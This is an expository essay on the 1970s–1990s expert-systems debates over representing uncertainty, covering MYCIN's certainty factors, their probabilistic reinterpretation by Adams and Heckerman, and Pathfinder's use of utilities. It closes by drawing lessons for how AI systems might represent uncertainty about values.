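# The expert-systems debates over uncertainty and what they teach about AI uncertainty over values

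## Expert systems, probability and the kinds of uncertainty about values

An expert system is a computer program that reasons from rules or other knowledge supplied by human specialists. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the builders of these programs disagreed, sometimes sharply, about how a program should represent uncertainty. Some favored probabilities, while others thought probability unworkable for problems of realistic size and devised substitutes. Nearly all of the argument concerned uncertainty about facts, such as which bacterium is causing an infection. Designers of current AI systems face that kind of uncertainty too, but they must also decide what a system should do when it is unclear what would be right, or what the people it serves want. Whether the older findings help with those decisions depends on what the uncertainty is about and what the numbers used to represent it mean.

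### MYCIN and its task

Much of the argument started with MYCIN, a program that physicians and computer scientists at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating bacterial infections. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, collected about a decade of work on it. According to the book's opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds what the specialists know, in MYCIN's case mostly as rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine applies those rules to a case. MYCIN's engine worked mainly backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, then tried to establish their premises in the same way, until it reached a question for the doctor.

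Choosing an antibiotic takes four decisions. The doctor must first judge whether the patient has a significant infection, since bacteria live harmlessly in healthy people and can also contaminate a sample. The doctor then identifies the organism, or at least a range of possible organisms, lists the drugs that might work, and picks the best one for this patient, given allergies, age and kidney function. This is hard because a laboratory usually needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify an organism, and a very ill patient may not be able to wait.

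*Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) includes a sample consultation in which a doctor used MYCIN for a 55-year-old man with a bacterial infection of the blood. The doctor typed "unknown" for the organism's identity and then answered questions about its shape, its staining and how it grew. MYCIN listed six organisms that might be responsible and proposed two drugs that together covered all six. It had about 200 rules at the time. One was roughly that if the infection is a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that MYCIN used to represent how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis.

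MYCIN needed such numbers because its medical experts would say only that an observation "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it, as the MYCIN team recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book. The rules of DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, held without qualification. The MYCIN team first meant to treat the weights on its rules as probabilities between 0 and 1 and combine them with Bayes' theorem, but it gradually gave up that reading.

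### Degrees of belief, Bayes' theorem and utility

A probability can describe how often something happens in a long series of trials, or how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. In *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, Henrion, Breese and Horvitz illustrated the difference with the discovery of a room-temperature superconductor before 2000. There is no series of repeated trials for such an event, so someone who equates probability with frequency will not give it a probability, while someone who treats probability as degree of belief will. Builders of expert systems mostly needed degrees of belief, or credences. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, used more than 14,000 probabilities, some of them around one in a million. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) explained that measuring them all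 by experiment would have taken far too much time and money, so an expert pathologist supplied them.

Bayes' theorem states how a credence should change when evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For example, Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, can look like mononucleosis, a benign infection, under the microscope. Suppose a pathologist is sure that a patient has one or the other and gives Hodgkin's a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a feature of the tissue appears in 80% of Hodgkin's cases and 20% of mononucleosis cases. The likelihood ratio is 4, so finding the feature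 raises the odds of Hodgkin's to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the pathologist had started at 1%, the same feature would have raised the probability only to about 4%.

If the pathologist finds a second feature that also has a likelihood ratio of 4, multiplying again gives odds of 16 to 9, or 64%. That step is correct only if the two features are conditionally independent, meaning that once the disease is known, finding one feature doesn't change the probability of the other. If the second feature always accompanies the first, it adds no information and the probability should stay at 31%. In practice, features are often dependent. Heckerman and colleagues noted that in certain lymph-node diseases, abundant follicles (clusters of immune cells) make it much more likely that the channels between them are partly or wholly destroyed.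 A program that counts both findings at full strength will therefore be overconfident.

A credence alone does not settle what to do, so decision theory adds utility, a number for how good an outcome is, separate from how likely it is. An action's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, and the theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Henrion and colleagues observed that many but not all people who examine the axioms behind this rule find them compelling.

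The earlier patient with a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease can start a harsh treatment now or wait for clearer signs. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, Hodgkin's with prompt treatment rates 80, Hodgkin's with delayed treatment 20, and mononucleosis without the harsh treatment 100. One such patient dreads the treatment and rates having it needlessly at 70. Treating now then has an expected utility of 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 70 = 71, against 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 for waiting. Another patient minds the treatment much less and rates having it needlessly at 95, which raises the expected utility of treating now to 93.5, while waiting stays at 92. The two patients have the same probabilities but should make opposite choices because they rate needless treatment differently.

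### Why early builders distrusted probability

Without simplifying assumptions, a probabilistic program needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of the variables. Twenty yes-no variables have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, the last one follows from the others, so somebody must supply 1,048,575 numbers. Twenty variables is a very small problem compared with Pathfinder, which covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features.

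The first medical programs avoided the explosion by using the simple Bayes model, which Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed for diagnosis in 1959. The model assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that all findings are conditionally independent given the disease. If one of the 20 variables is a disease and the other 19 are findings, the model needs one starting probability for the disease and two probabilities for each finding, for a total of 39 numbers.

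On small problems this worked surprisingly well. Henrion and colleagues cited a program by F. T. de Dombal and co-workers that correctly diagnosed over 90% of cases of acute abdominal pain, while expert physicians averaged 65% to 80%. Several other early systems also matched or outperformed experts.

Enthusiasm nevertheless faded in the early 1970s. Critics pointed out that the successful programs covered narrow areas of medicine, and argued that the errors would become unacceptable as the areas grew. Some data supported them. One group, whose work Heckerman and colleagues summarised, found that a simple Bayes program became significantly less accurate as the number of features rose, and traced the decline to features that were not conditionally independent. Another group showed that the independence assumption could be unrealistic even in a small domain. The assumption of a single disease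 could also fail, since patients can have two illnesses at once, but it suited lymph nodes, where diseases that occur together almost always appear in different nodes or different regions of the same node. The model was nicknamed "idiot's Bayes".

There were also less mathematical reasons. The early programs were awkward to use, and their builders paid little attention to how clinicians worked. Critics thought a page of conditional probabilities looked nothing like a physician's reasoning, which made the results hard to explain and trust. If-then rules seemed much closer to that reasoning, and builders could apparently add or remove them one at a time.

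These complaints apply more to the simple Bayes model than to probability itself. Henrion and colleagues called it a misconception that every Bayesian scheme must assume that diseases are mutually exclusive and findings are independent. But in the early 1970s most builders of expert systems saw few options between a model that needed 39 numbers and one that needed a million, so the misconception was easy to hold.

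### What "uncertainty about values" can mean

Pathfinder's builders did face a question about values, that of the two patients who should choose differently. They thought a diagnostic program should use the patient's own utilities, but questioning every patient would have been extremely slow and expensive. So they used the utilities of their chief pathologist, Bharat Nathwani, to stand for a representative patient. When they replaced these with values that suited someone else, the program's recommended diagnosis could change significantly. Heckerman and colleagues therefore did not let it recommend diagnoses at all. It gave probabilities and advised only on which feature to examine next. In an informal study, that advice hardly depended on the utilities. This was a sensible solution, but it relied on a doctor and a patient making the final choice, so it isn't available to a system that acts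 on its own.

For such a system, "uncertainty about values" can mean at least three things, which need different treatment. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral claims or theories are correct. A system may also be unsure what particular people want, which is a question about their minds, not about ethics. The phrase can also refer to disagreement between people, which may involve no uncertainty at all, since each person can be certain and an observer can know exactly who holds which view.

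Suppose an unconscious patient on a ventilator has little chance of recovery, and an AI system advising the hospital reports "60% in favour of continuing treatment". The figure might be the system's credence that the duty to preserve life outweighs the case for letting the patient die. It might be the estimated probability that this patient, if able to speak, would ask to continue. Or it might be the share of survey respondents who would continue treatment in such a case.

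The right next step depends on which of these it is. If the doubt is about the patient's wishes, the hospital should ask the family and search for a written statement, and a clear statement could move the figure close to 0 or 100. The statement would do little to settle which moral theory is correct, because the relevant evidence there is argument. A larger survey would measure the split in opinion more precisely, but if people really divide 60 to 40, more surveying will not move the number toward 0 or 100. A program could also reach 60% by averaging a 90% probability that the patient wants treatment with 30% support for it in the survey, and a reader who saw only the result could not recover either figure.

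### The dispute from the mid-1970s to the early 1990s

The builders of expert systems dealt mostly with uncertainty about facts. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the certainty-factor model in 1975, and J. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital analysed its hidden assumptions in a paper the next year. The MYCIN team later reprinted a shortened version as *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. Shortliffe had already made several of the same points in an internal memo in January 1976, and had proposed a version of the model that would also use the starting probabilities of hypotheses. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but largely, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, because MYCIN was making excellent decisions without it.

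Two other approaches date from the same year. Glenn Shafer's book on evidence extended earlier work by Arthur Dempster and offered belief functions, in which support for a claim and support for its negation may sum to less than 1. The research institute SRI built PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits. Its rules carried quantities related to likelihood ratios, so it stayed closer to probability than MYCIN did.

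By the early 1980s, the defenders of probability were outsiders. Parsons (1994), in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, recalled that mainstream researchers thought probabilistic methods required too much computation and data for realistic applications, and that anyone who called probability adequate met a "somewhat frosty reception". The probabilists responded by organising their own meeting in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985, named in its proceedings, Kanal and Lemmer (1986), *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence*, as the Workshop on Probability and Uncertainty in AI. The papers listed in *1st UAI 1985*, a page of the online computer-science bibliography dblp, include one by David Spiegelhalter on probabilistic reasoning in expert systems and one by Ben Wise and Max Henrion on how to compare other schemes with probability. The meeting became annual, and its early years were heated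 because some attendees believed that handling uncertainty took more than probability.

In the second half of the 1980s, opinion shifted toward probability. David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz argued in 1987 and 1988 that uncertain rules do not combine as independently of one another as logical rules do. Heckerman's later article *The Certainty-Factor Model* concluded that the model, devised to avoid the assumptions of simple Bayes, was no more useful than simple Bayes and sometimes assumed even more. Meanwhile, Judea Pearl and others were developing Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables with a probability table for each, which together define one joint distribution. These networks gave builders an option they had lacked, between specifying 39 numbers and specifying a million. The Pathfinder project explored several of the competing approaches. It began in 1983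 with plain logical rules, considered fuzzy methods, built a version on Dempster and Shafer's theory, and then returned to probability.

Practice changed more slowly than theory. In 1992 Heckerman and colleagues still described certainty factors as the most popular way to manage uncertainty in rule-based systems. Parsons, who considered himself a non-probabilist, thought that by the end of the 1980s probabilists and non-probabilists had decided to respect each other's views. He gathered from conversations he overheard at the meetings that the probabilists believed they had won.

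## How MYCIN's certainty factors worked and what they assumed

Certainty factors (CFs) became popular partly because they were easy to compute, as van der Gaag (1988) noted in *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*. An expert attached one number to each rule, and a few short formulas used those numbers to calculate the certainty of each conclusion. Shortliffe and Buchanan offered the scheme as an alternative to probability. Later analysis showed that its main formula, in the revised form that MYCIN eventually used, is Bayes' theorem on a different scale.

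### Measures of belief and disbelief

Shortliffe and Buchanan had practical reasons for not treating the numbers on MYCIN's rules as probabilities. Data were scarce, and Bayes' theorem did not fit easily into a program that reasoned backwards through rules. An expert's response to one rule gave them another reason. The rule was that if an organism stains a certain way, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The expert stood by the 0.7 but would not agree that the same observations were evidence, to degree 0.3, that the organism was something else. If 0.7 were a probability, the expert would have to agree, because the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1. In their 1975 paper, they sided with the expert, drawing on philosophical work on confirmation, where evidence can support a hypothesis without giving any support to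 its negation.

The MYCIN team did not abandon probability entirely. Patrick Suppes, a professor on Shortliffe's thesis committee, urged him to relate certainty factors to the conventional rules of probability. Suppes also asked whether the model described how physicians do think or how they ought to think. The team answered that it did neither, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, because they wanted a program that made good decisions which doctors could follow.

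The resulting definitions use P(h), the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e), its probability afterwards. Leaving aside hypotheses that are already certain or impossible, they are:

measure of belief, MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)) if the evidence raises the probability, otherwise 0

measure of disbelief, MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h) if the evidence lowers the probability, otherwise 0

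certainty factor, CF = MB − MD

If evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to 60%, it covers 40 of the 80 points that separated the hypothesis from certainty, so the CF is 0.5. If evidence lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, it covers half the distance to zero, so the CF is −0.5. By these definitions, evidence with a CF of 0.7 for "streptococcus" has a CF of −0.7 for "not streptococcus", rather than the 0.3 that would follow if CFs were probabilities.

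In practice nobody gave MYCIN a value for P(h). The team defended this by arguing that the program's main question, the identity of an organism, has many possible answers, each with a small starting probability. When P(h) is small, the CF is almost the same as P(h|e). For example, a rise from 1% to 60% gives a CF of about 0.6. But MYCIN also used CFs for yes-no questions, where one of the two answers must start at 50% or more. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a CF of only 0.2.

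### The combination rules

When two rules support the same hypothesis with CFs of x and y, both positive, MYCIN combined them in parallel:

combined CF = x + y(1 − x)

CFs of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The 0.6 is 0.4 short of certainty, and the 0.5 closes half of that gap. The order makes no difference. Two negative CFs combine the same way with the signs reversed, so −0.6 and −0.5 give −0.8.

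Serial combination applies when the conclusion of one rule is the premise of another. MYCIN multiplied the second rule's CF by the CF of its premise if the premise's CF was positive. Otherwise the rule contributed nothing. If a premise had several conditions joined by "and", MYCIN used the smallest of their CFs, and if they were joined by "or", it used the largest. Heckerman illustrated this with a rule that chest pain and shortness of breath indicate a heart attack, with a CF of 0.9. If a patient's grimace supports chest pain with a CF of 0.7 and a hand at the throat supports shortness of breath with a CF of 0.9, the CF for a heart attack is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. With "or" in place of "and", it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

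These rules for combining certainty factors could give different answers when the same knowledge was written in different ways. MYCIN didn't accept "or" as the main connective of a premise, so rule writers split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. Suppose the expert gives D a certainty factor of 0.5 if any of the three holds, and all three hold. A single rule with "or" would give D 0.5, but the three separate rules reinforce one another and give 0.875. The team knew about the discrepancy but never changed the program, because no clear need arose.

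### Weak evidence and contrary evidence

MYCIN also had a cutoff. If the CF of a premise was 0.2 or less, the program treated the premise as unknown and did not apply the rule. Without the cutoff, it would have asked the doctor extra questions to pursue conclusions that could gain very little support. The team regarded the cutoff as a practical device, not part of the theory.

The 0.2 cutoff did cause an argument within the project. In early 1976 Victor Yu, who was developing the meningitis rules, used a scale that included CFs of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15, and relied on weak findings to add up. Under the parallel rule, two findings at 0.1 give 0.19, which MYCIN treated as unknown, while three give 0.27, which it accepted. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected that nobody had a firm sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1, though differences that small could decide whether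 a rule fired. Yu replied that he had chosen 0.2 only to fit the existing system and would happily use another cutoff.

Weak evidence could also add up too quickly. Ten rules that each contribute 0.1 combine to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, and thirty combine to about 0.96. Mitch Model noticed this while investigating the CF model for another program. The problem never became serious in MYCIN's field, and the team thought damping factors could fix it in fields where it mattered.

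Contrary evidence was a more pressing problem. The original program combined all the favorable evidence into one MB and all the unfavorable evidence into one MD, and subtracted the MD from the MB. Eight or nine rules with CFs between 0.4 and 0.8 could produce an MB of 0.999. If one rule then counted against the hypothesis at 0.8, the result was 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199, just under the cutoff. One contrary rule could thus cancel any amount of support, which sometimes led MYCIN to wrong conclusions.

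Bill van Melle revised the formula for a positive and a negative CF:

combined CF = (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of |x| and |y|)

For 0.999 and −0.8 this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. The revision also let MYCIN store one running total for each hypothesis. Under the old scheme it had to keep MB and MD apart, because subtracting as the evidence arrived would have made the result depend on the order. For example, combining 0.6, 0.5 and −0.5 in that order would have given 0.3, but 0.55 if the −0.5 came second. Van Melle's formula gives 0.6 either way, since the 0.5 and the −0.5 cancel. From about 1977 the team used it in all systems built with EMYCIN, the general-purpose shell derived from MYCIN.

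### Adams's analysis

Adams showed in 1976 that much of the supposed alternative to probability could be derived from it. His argument in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* is easiest to follow in terms of doubt. After a finding, the fraction of the original doubt that remains is 1 − MB. If two findings are independent both in the whole population and among people without the disease, Bayes' theorem implies that these fractions multiply. With MBs of 0.6 and 0.5, the remaining fraction is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the combined MB is 0.8, as in MYCIN. A matching argument gives the rule for MD.

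Independence in the whole population is a very strong condition. Suppose 1 patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding with an MB of 0.7 raises the probability to 8 in 11. If a second finding is independent of the first, both in the population and among people with the disease, it must multiply the probability by the same factor whether or not the first is present. That factor can be at most 11/8, or the probability with both findings would exceed 1, so the second finding's MB must be below 0.04. An expert using MYCIN could still enter 0.5. Adams pointed out that most researchers assumed independence only within each of a set of mutually exclusive groups, which does not create this restriction.

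He also found that CFs could rank hypotheses in the wrong order. If evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%, their CFs are 0.5 and 0.75. The less probable hypothesis has the higher CF because it gained more. This mattered less in MYCIN than it might have elsewhere, because MYCIN chose drugs to cover a group of leading hypotheses and did not have to pick one.

The remaining rules had weaker support. The "and" rule, which also covered pairs of hypotheses, can give a positive MB to two mutually exclusive hypotheses both being true. Adams could not justify the serial rule even under favorable assumptions. He did not dispute that the program worked, and thought it had probably avoided these problems because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple. He warned against expecting similar success from the model in many other fields.

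### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Certainty factors still had defenders at Stanford despite such criticism. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalled that when he joined the AI program there in the early 1980s, people told him "very clearly" that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty and that certainty factors were better. He had just spent six years studying physics and was taken aback.

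Heckerman (1986) showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, from the proceedings of the 1985 Los Angeles workshop, that the original definition of CFs conflicts with the way the model combines evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 40% and two pieces of evidence have CFs of 0.7 and −0.5. By the 1975 definition, the CF of 0.7 moves the probability 70% of the way from 40% to 100%, which is 82%, and the CF of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the other order, the probability first halves to 20% and then rises to 76%. But Shortliffe and Buchanan required that the order of the evidence not matter. The conflict arises because the model gives each rule a fixed CF, whatever evidence came before, while the definition measures a gain as a fraction of the distance to 100% and a loss as a fraction of the distance to 0%.

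Heckerman kept the requirements and dropped the definition. Besides making order irrelevant, he required that a CF of 0 should change nothing, that equal and opposite CFs should cancel, that 1 and −1 should mean proof and disproof, and that a rule's effect should not depend on other evidence. He then asked which functions of the probabilities before and after the evidence meet these requirements. Every one of them turns out to be a function of the likelihood ratio, L. There are infinitely many, because the same ratio can be written on many scales, and one of them yields MYCIN's revised parallel rule exactly:

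CF = (L − 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L − 1 if L is below 1

A CF of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a CF of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios multiply to 5, which converts back to a CF of (5 − 1) / 5 = 0.8, the same as MYCIN's answer. In the example that depended on order, the ratios are 3.33 and 0.5. Their product, 1.67, raises the hypothesis's probability from 40% to about 53%, whichever piece of evidence comes first.

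If CFs are transformed likelihood ratios, van Melle's formula is what Bayes' theorem requires for combining evidence of opposite signs. An MB of 0.999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1,000, and a CF of −0.8 to a ratio of 0.2. Multiplying them gives 200, which corresponds to a CF of 0.995. The old formula subtracted 0.8 from 0.999 to get 0.199, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 1.25, so it lost nearly all the supporting evidence.

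Charles Peirce had described the idea behind this in 1878. He noticed that the logarithms of likelihood ratios add, and called the logarithm the "weight of evidence". Heckerman listed Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among those who later discovered the same property independently.

The new reading gives very different probabilities from the old one. The table shows what each implies for a hypothesis that starts at 1%.

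| CF | Likelihood ratio | Probability under the 1975 definition | Probability under the likelihood-ratio reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 21% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 51% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 80% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99% | 50% |

This also makes the rapid convergence toward 1 less troubling. Ten rules with CFs of 0.1 produce a combined CF of 0.65, but their combined likelihood ratio is about 2.9, which raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to less than 3%. The 0.65 seems excessive only if it is read as a probability. MYCIN's users could easily have read it that way, since under the original definition the CF and the probability were nearly the same for rare organisms.

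The serial rule fared worse in Heckerman's analysis. His example was a program that predicts whether someone does social work. Being an extrovert supports that conclusion with a CF of 0.4, and liking solo backpacking trips counts against being an extrovert with a CF of −0.5. If the backpacking is the only evidence, MYCIN's rule gives a CF of 0 for social work, because a premise with a negative CF has no effect. But if introverts are less likely to do social work, the backpacking is evidence against it. If not being an extrovert has a CF of −0.4 for social work, Heckerman's probabilistic version of the rule gives −0.2. He concluded that MYCIN's serial rule has no probabilistic interpretation.

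In a later article, Heckerman was more generous and described the serial, "and" and "or" rules as close approximations to probability. That seems fair for the serial rule when a false premise carries little information, but in the backpacker example it carries a lot. Van der Gaag tested the model against its original definitions and found some parts consistent with probability theory and others not.

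### The hidden independence assumptions

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and also given its negation. Simple Bayes assumes independence given each of the competing hypotheses. If there are only two hypotheses, say disease and no disease, both models make the same assumptions. With three or more, the CF model assumes more, because the negation of one hypothesis is a mixture of all the others.

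Heckerman gave the example of identifying an unknown aircraft from clues such as its speed and size. To put numbers on it, suppose the aircraft is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Each of two clues appears for 50% of aircraft of type A, 90% of type B and 10% of type C, and the clues are independent within each type, so simple Bayes handles the case correctly. Each clue also appears for half of the aircraft that are not type A, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a CF of 0 for type A. The CF model combines the two zeros into zero, which leaves the probability of type A at 33%. But both clues together appear for 25% of type A, 81% of type B and 1% of type C, so the correct probability is about 23%. The model's answer is wrong because the clues are not independent among aircraft that are not type A. Finding one clue suggests type B, which makes the other more likely.

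Shortliffe and Buchanan devised the CF model for MYCIN, but MYCIN did not meet the model's conditions because it had to choose among many organisms. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988), Heckerman used Pathfinder, the lymph-node program, to compare simple Bayes with a method that made the same independence assumption as the CF model and a third method related to Dempster-Shafer theory. Simple Bayes performed best. The comparison covers only one field of medicine, but that field has many competing diseases, and the theory predicts that the stronger independence assumption will do harm in such fields.

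The model also requires a tree-shaped network of rules, in which no observation can reach the same conclusion by two routes. Suppose one laboratory result supports two intermediate conclusions at 0.8, and each of these supports a diagnosis at 0.5. Each route contributes 0.4, and the parallel rule combines them into 0.64, as if they came from two separate results. MYCIN's network was not a tree, so its builders added special procedures to handle this problem. Even with a tree, the model can give wrong answers, for instance when a burglary and an earthquake are competing explanations for the same alarm.

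Heckerman's proof is not specific to medicine, although he did not discuss ethics. An AI system might give each moral consideration a number from −1 to 1 and combine the numbers by rules that meet the same requirements. If the numbers stand for changes in credence that an act is wrong, the proof applies. The system would then assume, for example, that "it breaks a promise" and "it deceives someone" are independent among wrong acts and among acts that are not wrong. That is doubtful, since many broken promises involve deception. If the numbers stand for how much each consideration matters, the proof does not apply, because they are not changes in belief.

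### Did one number per rule ask less of experts?

Some members of the MYCIN team knew of these weaknesses early but accepted them, preferring a "one-number calculus" to a sounder one that would have required two or more estimates for each rule.

The CF model needs fewer numbers than simple Bayes because it leaves information out. For one disease and 19 findings, simple Bayes needs 39 numbers, while the CF model needs 19 if each finding has one rule. In terms of likelihood ratios, the 20 numbers it omits are the starting probability of the disease and, for each finding, a second ratio for when the doctor looks for the finding and does not see it. An expert who thinks an absent symptom is informative has to write another rule with its own CF, which narrows the gap between the two counts.

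Even a single number can be hard to give. The builders of early versions of MYCIN asked experts vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis. Heckerman suggested a clearer question, which still had to be asked only once per rule. The expert imagines that the hypothesis starts at 50% and says how probable it is given the evidence. An answer of 83% means a likelihood ratio of about 5, or a CF of 0.8.

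The task was harder because the rules ran from symptom to disease, while physicians generally prefer to judge how likely a symptom is given a disease. Heckerman noted that the likelihood of a symptom given a disease is a fairly stable property of the disease, whereas the probability of a disease given a symptom also depends on how common that disease is and how common the other diseases that could cause the symptom are.

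The largest hidden burden was checking that the rules were independent. Shortliffe's thesis had told rule writers to put dependent evidence into a single rule and to screen new rules for improper interactions. Clancey admitted in a 1976 memo that he had read the thesis several times but understood the problem only after trying his own example, about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain had a CF of 0.1 for rain, many clouds also had 0.1, and summer had −0.9. With all three present, the program's formula gave −0.71, but Clancey would have said 0.5, because clouds and a rain forecast meant much more to him in summer than in winter. Van Melle's later formula would have given about −0.88, even further from Clancey's estimate.

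Clancey concluded that rules are independent only if the formula gives the right answer for every combination of them that can occur. For ten rules about one conclusion, that could mean checking more than 1,000 combinations. An expert who skipped the check was assuming independence, as someone using simple Bayes does, but was less likely to notice. Schocken (1987), in *The Rational and Computational Scope of Probabilistic Rule-Based Expert Systems*, attacked the common belief that CFs suit problems with dependent evidence because the method never mentions independence. He argued that whether evidence is independent is a fact about the field, regardless of whether the notation can express it.

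Schocken also suggested why systems based on CFs often performed well anyway. He thought experienced builders added intermediate hypotheses that separated interacting pieces of evidence, until what remained was close to independent. If so, the builders' skill partly explains the systems' performance. Shortliffe himself later wrote a paper with Heckerman, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that discusses the model's theoretical and practical limitations and recommends Bayesian networks as a way to overcome many of them.

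## What MYCIN's numbers stood for and how much they mattered

MYCIN's builders meant a certainty factor (CF) to measure a change in belief. In practice, the numbers on the rules also reflected how dangerous an organism was and how far the expert trusted the rule. The program still gave good advice, partly because its recommendations did not depend much on the exact numbers.

### Several quantities in one number

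Some CFs were close to plain statistics. The rules linking a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, for instance, used published figures on how common each cause was. But *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most CFs mixed probability with costs and benefits. Its example is a rule about burned patients. Several organisms can infect a burn, but the rule suggested treating only for *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Rule writers gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight so that MYCIN would account for it when choosing drugs. If MYCIN was already considering *Pseudomonas* and the patient had a certain kind of skin lesion, another rule raised the weight again.

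A CF could also include doubt about the rule itself, or how "flaky" the team thought it was. A CF of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly definite 20%, or that the expert suspected some connection but was only 20% sure of it. An expert who was 90% certain that the right strength was 0.5 had no way to record the 90%.

It is unclear whether the experts were estimating changes in belief. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, says they were asked how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew the premises. But Horvitz and Heckerman (1985), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reported that the experts had given absolute degrees of belief, citing a personal communication from Larry Fagan, a member of the MYCIN project. The difference matters when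 a program combines the numbers. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 0.3 and two findings have no bearing on it. An expert asked for the probability of the disease given each finding will correctly answer 0.3 both times. MYCIN's formula would combine these into 0.51, when the probability should still be 0.3.

### What a later user cannot recover

Probability and seriousness change for different reasons. Suppose a burned patient has a 5% chance of a *Pseudomonas* infection. On an invented scale, missing the infection does 100 units of harm, and giving the right drug does 2, whether or not the patient needs it. The expected harm of withholding the drug is 5 units, more than the 2 from giving it, so the doctor should give it. Now suppose a new treatment rescues most patients whose infection is caught late, so the harm of missing it falls to 20 units while the probability of infection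 stays at 5%. The expected harm of withholding the drug falls to 1 unit, and the doctor should no longer give it.

A program that stored the two quantities separately would need only one correction, but in MYCIN somebody would have to go back to every rule that concluded *Pseudomonas* and ask its author how much of the CF was due to the organism's danger. If the author had left or forgotten, nobody could work this out from the number alone.

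Merging the quantities also distorts the arithmetic. Suppose the evidence justifies a CF of 0.2 for *Pseudomonas* from each of two findings, and a cautious expert doubles both to 0.4 because the organism is so dangerous. MYCIN would combine them into 0.64 instead of 0.36. It would count the danger once for each rule, even though an infection does not become more dangerous when more findings support the diagnosis.

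The builders came to accept much of this criticism. In *Major Lessons from This Work* they wrote that CFs were better seen as measures of "importance" than of probability or strength of belief, and that the theoretical justification for CFs had been flawed. They agreed that keeping belief and utility apart would have made sense in theory, but said that infectious-disease experts were not willing or able to supply the extra numbers.

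Pathfinder's builders did obtain such numbers a few years later. The program covered 51 diseases at the time, which made 2,601 pairs of an actual disease and a diagnosis. According to *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, the team's pathologist reduced these to 676 by grouping diseases with the same treatment and outlook. He rated serious outcomes by the chance of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again, and minor ones by how much he would pay to avoid them. For example, he would have paid $100 to avoid several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics, which his other answers made equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The work took him about 20 hours with two people trained in decision analysis, which is substantial but hardly prohibitive for a large medical program.

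None of these authors discussed moral uncertainty, but a single number could also merge the credence that an act is wrong with how serious the wrong would be. Suppose an AI system gives a weight of 0.6 to the objection that an action would deceive someone. The weight could reflect its designers' fair confidence that the deception would be a minor wrong, or their doubt that it would be wrong combined with a belief that it would be very serious if it were. A good argument that such deception is permissible should lower their credence that it is wrong, while evidence that it does little harm might lower only their estimate of its seriousness. A later user who sees only the 0.6 cannot make either correction properly. Scores learned from human ratings can also merge the two quantities.

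### The argument over defining the numbers

The dispute over Victor Yu's very small CFs was part of a wider argument about what the numbers meant. Members of the MYCIN project conducted it by email in February and March 1976. According to a summary by Carli Scott, another member, Yu kept to his scale, and when he disliked the program's answer he looked for missing information to add instead of adjusting a rule's CF.

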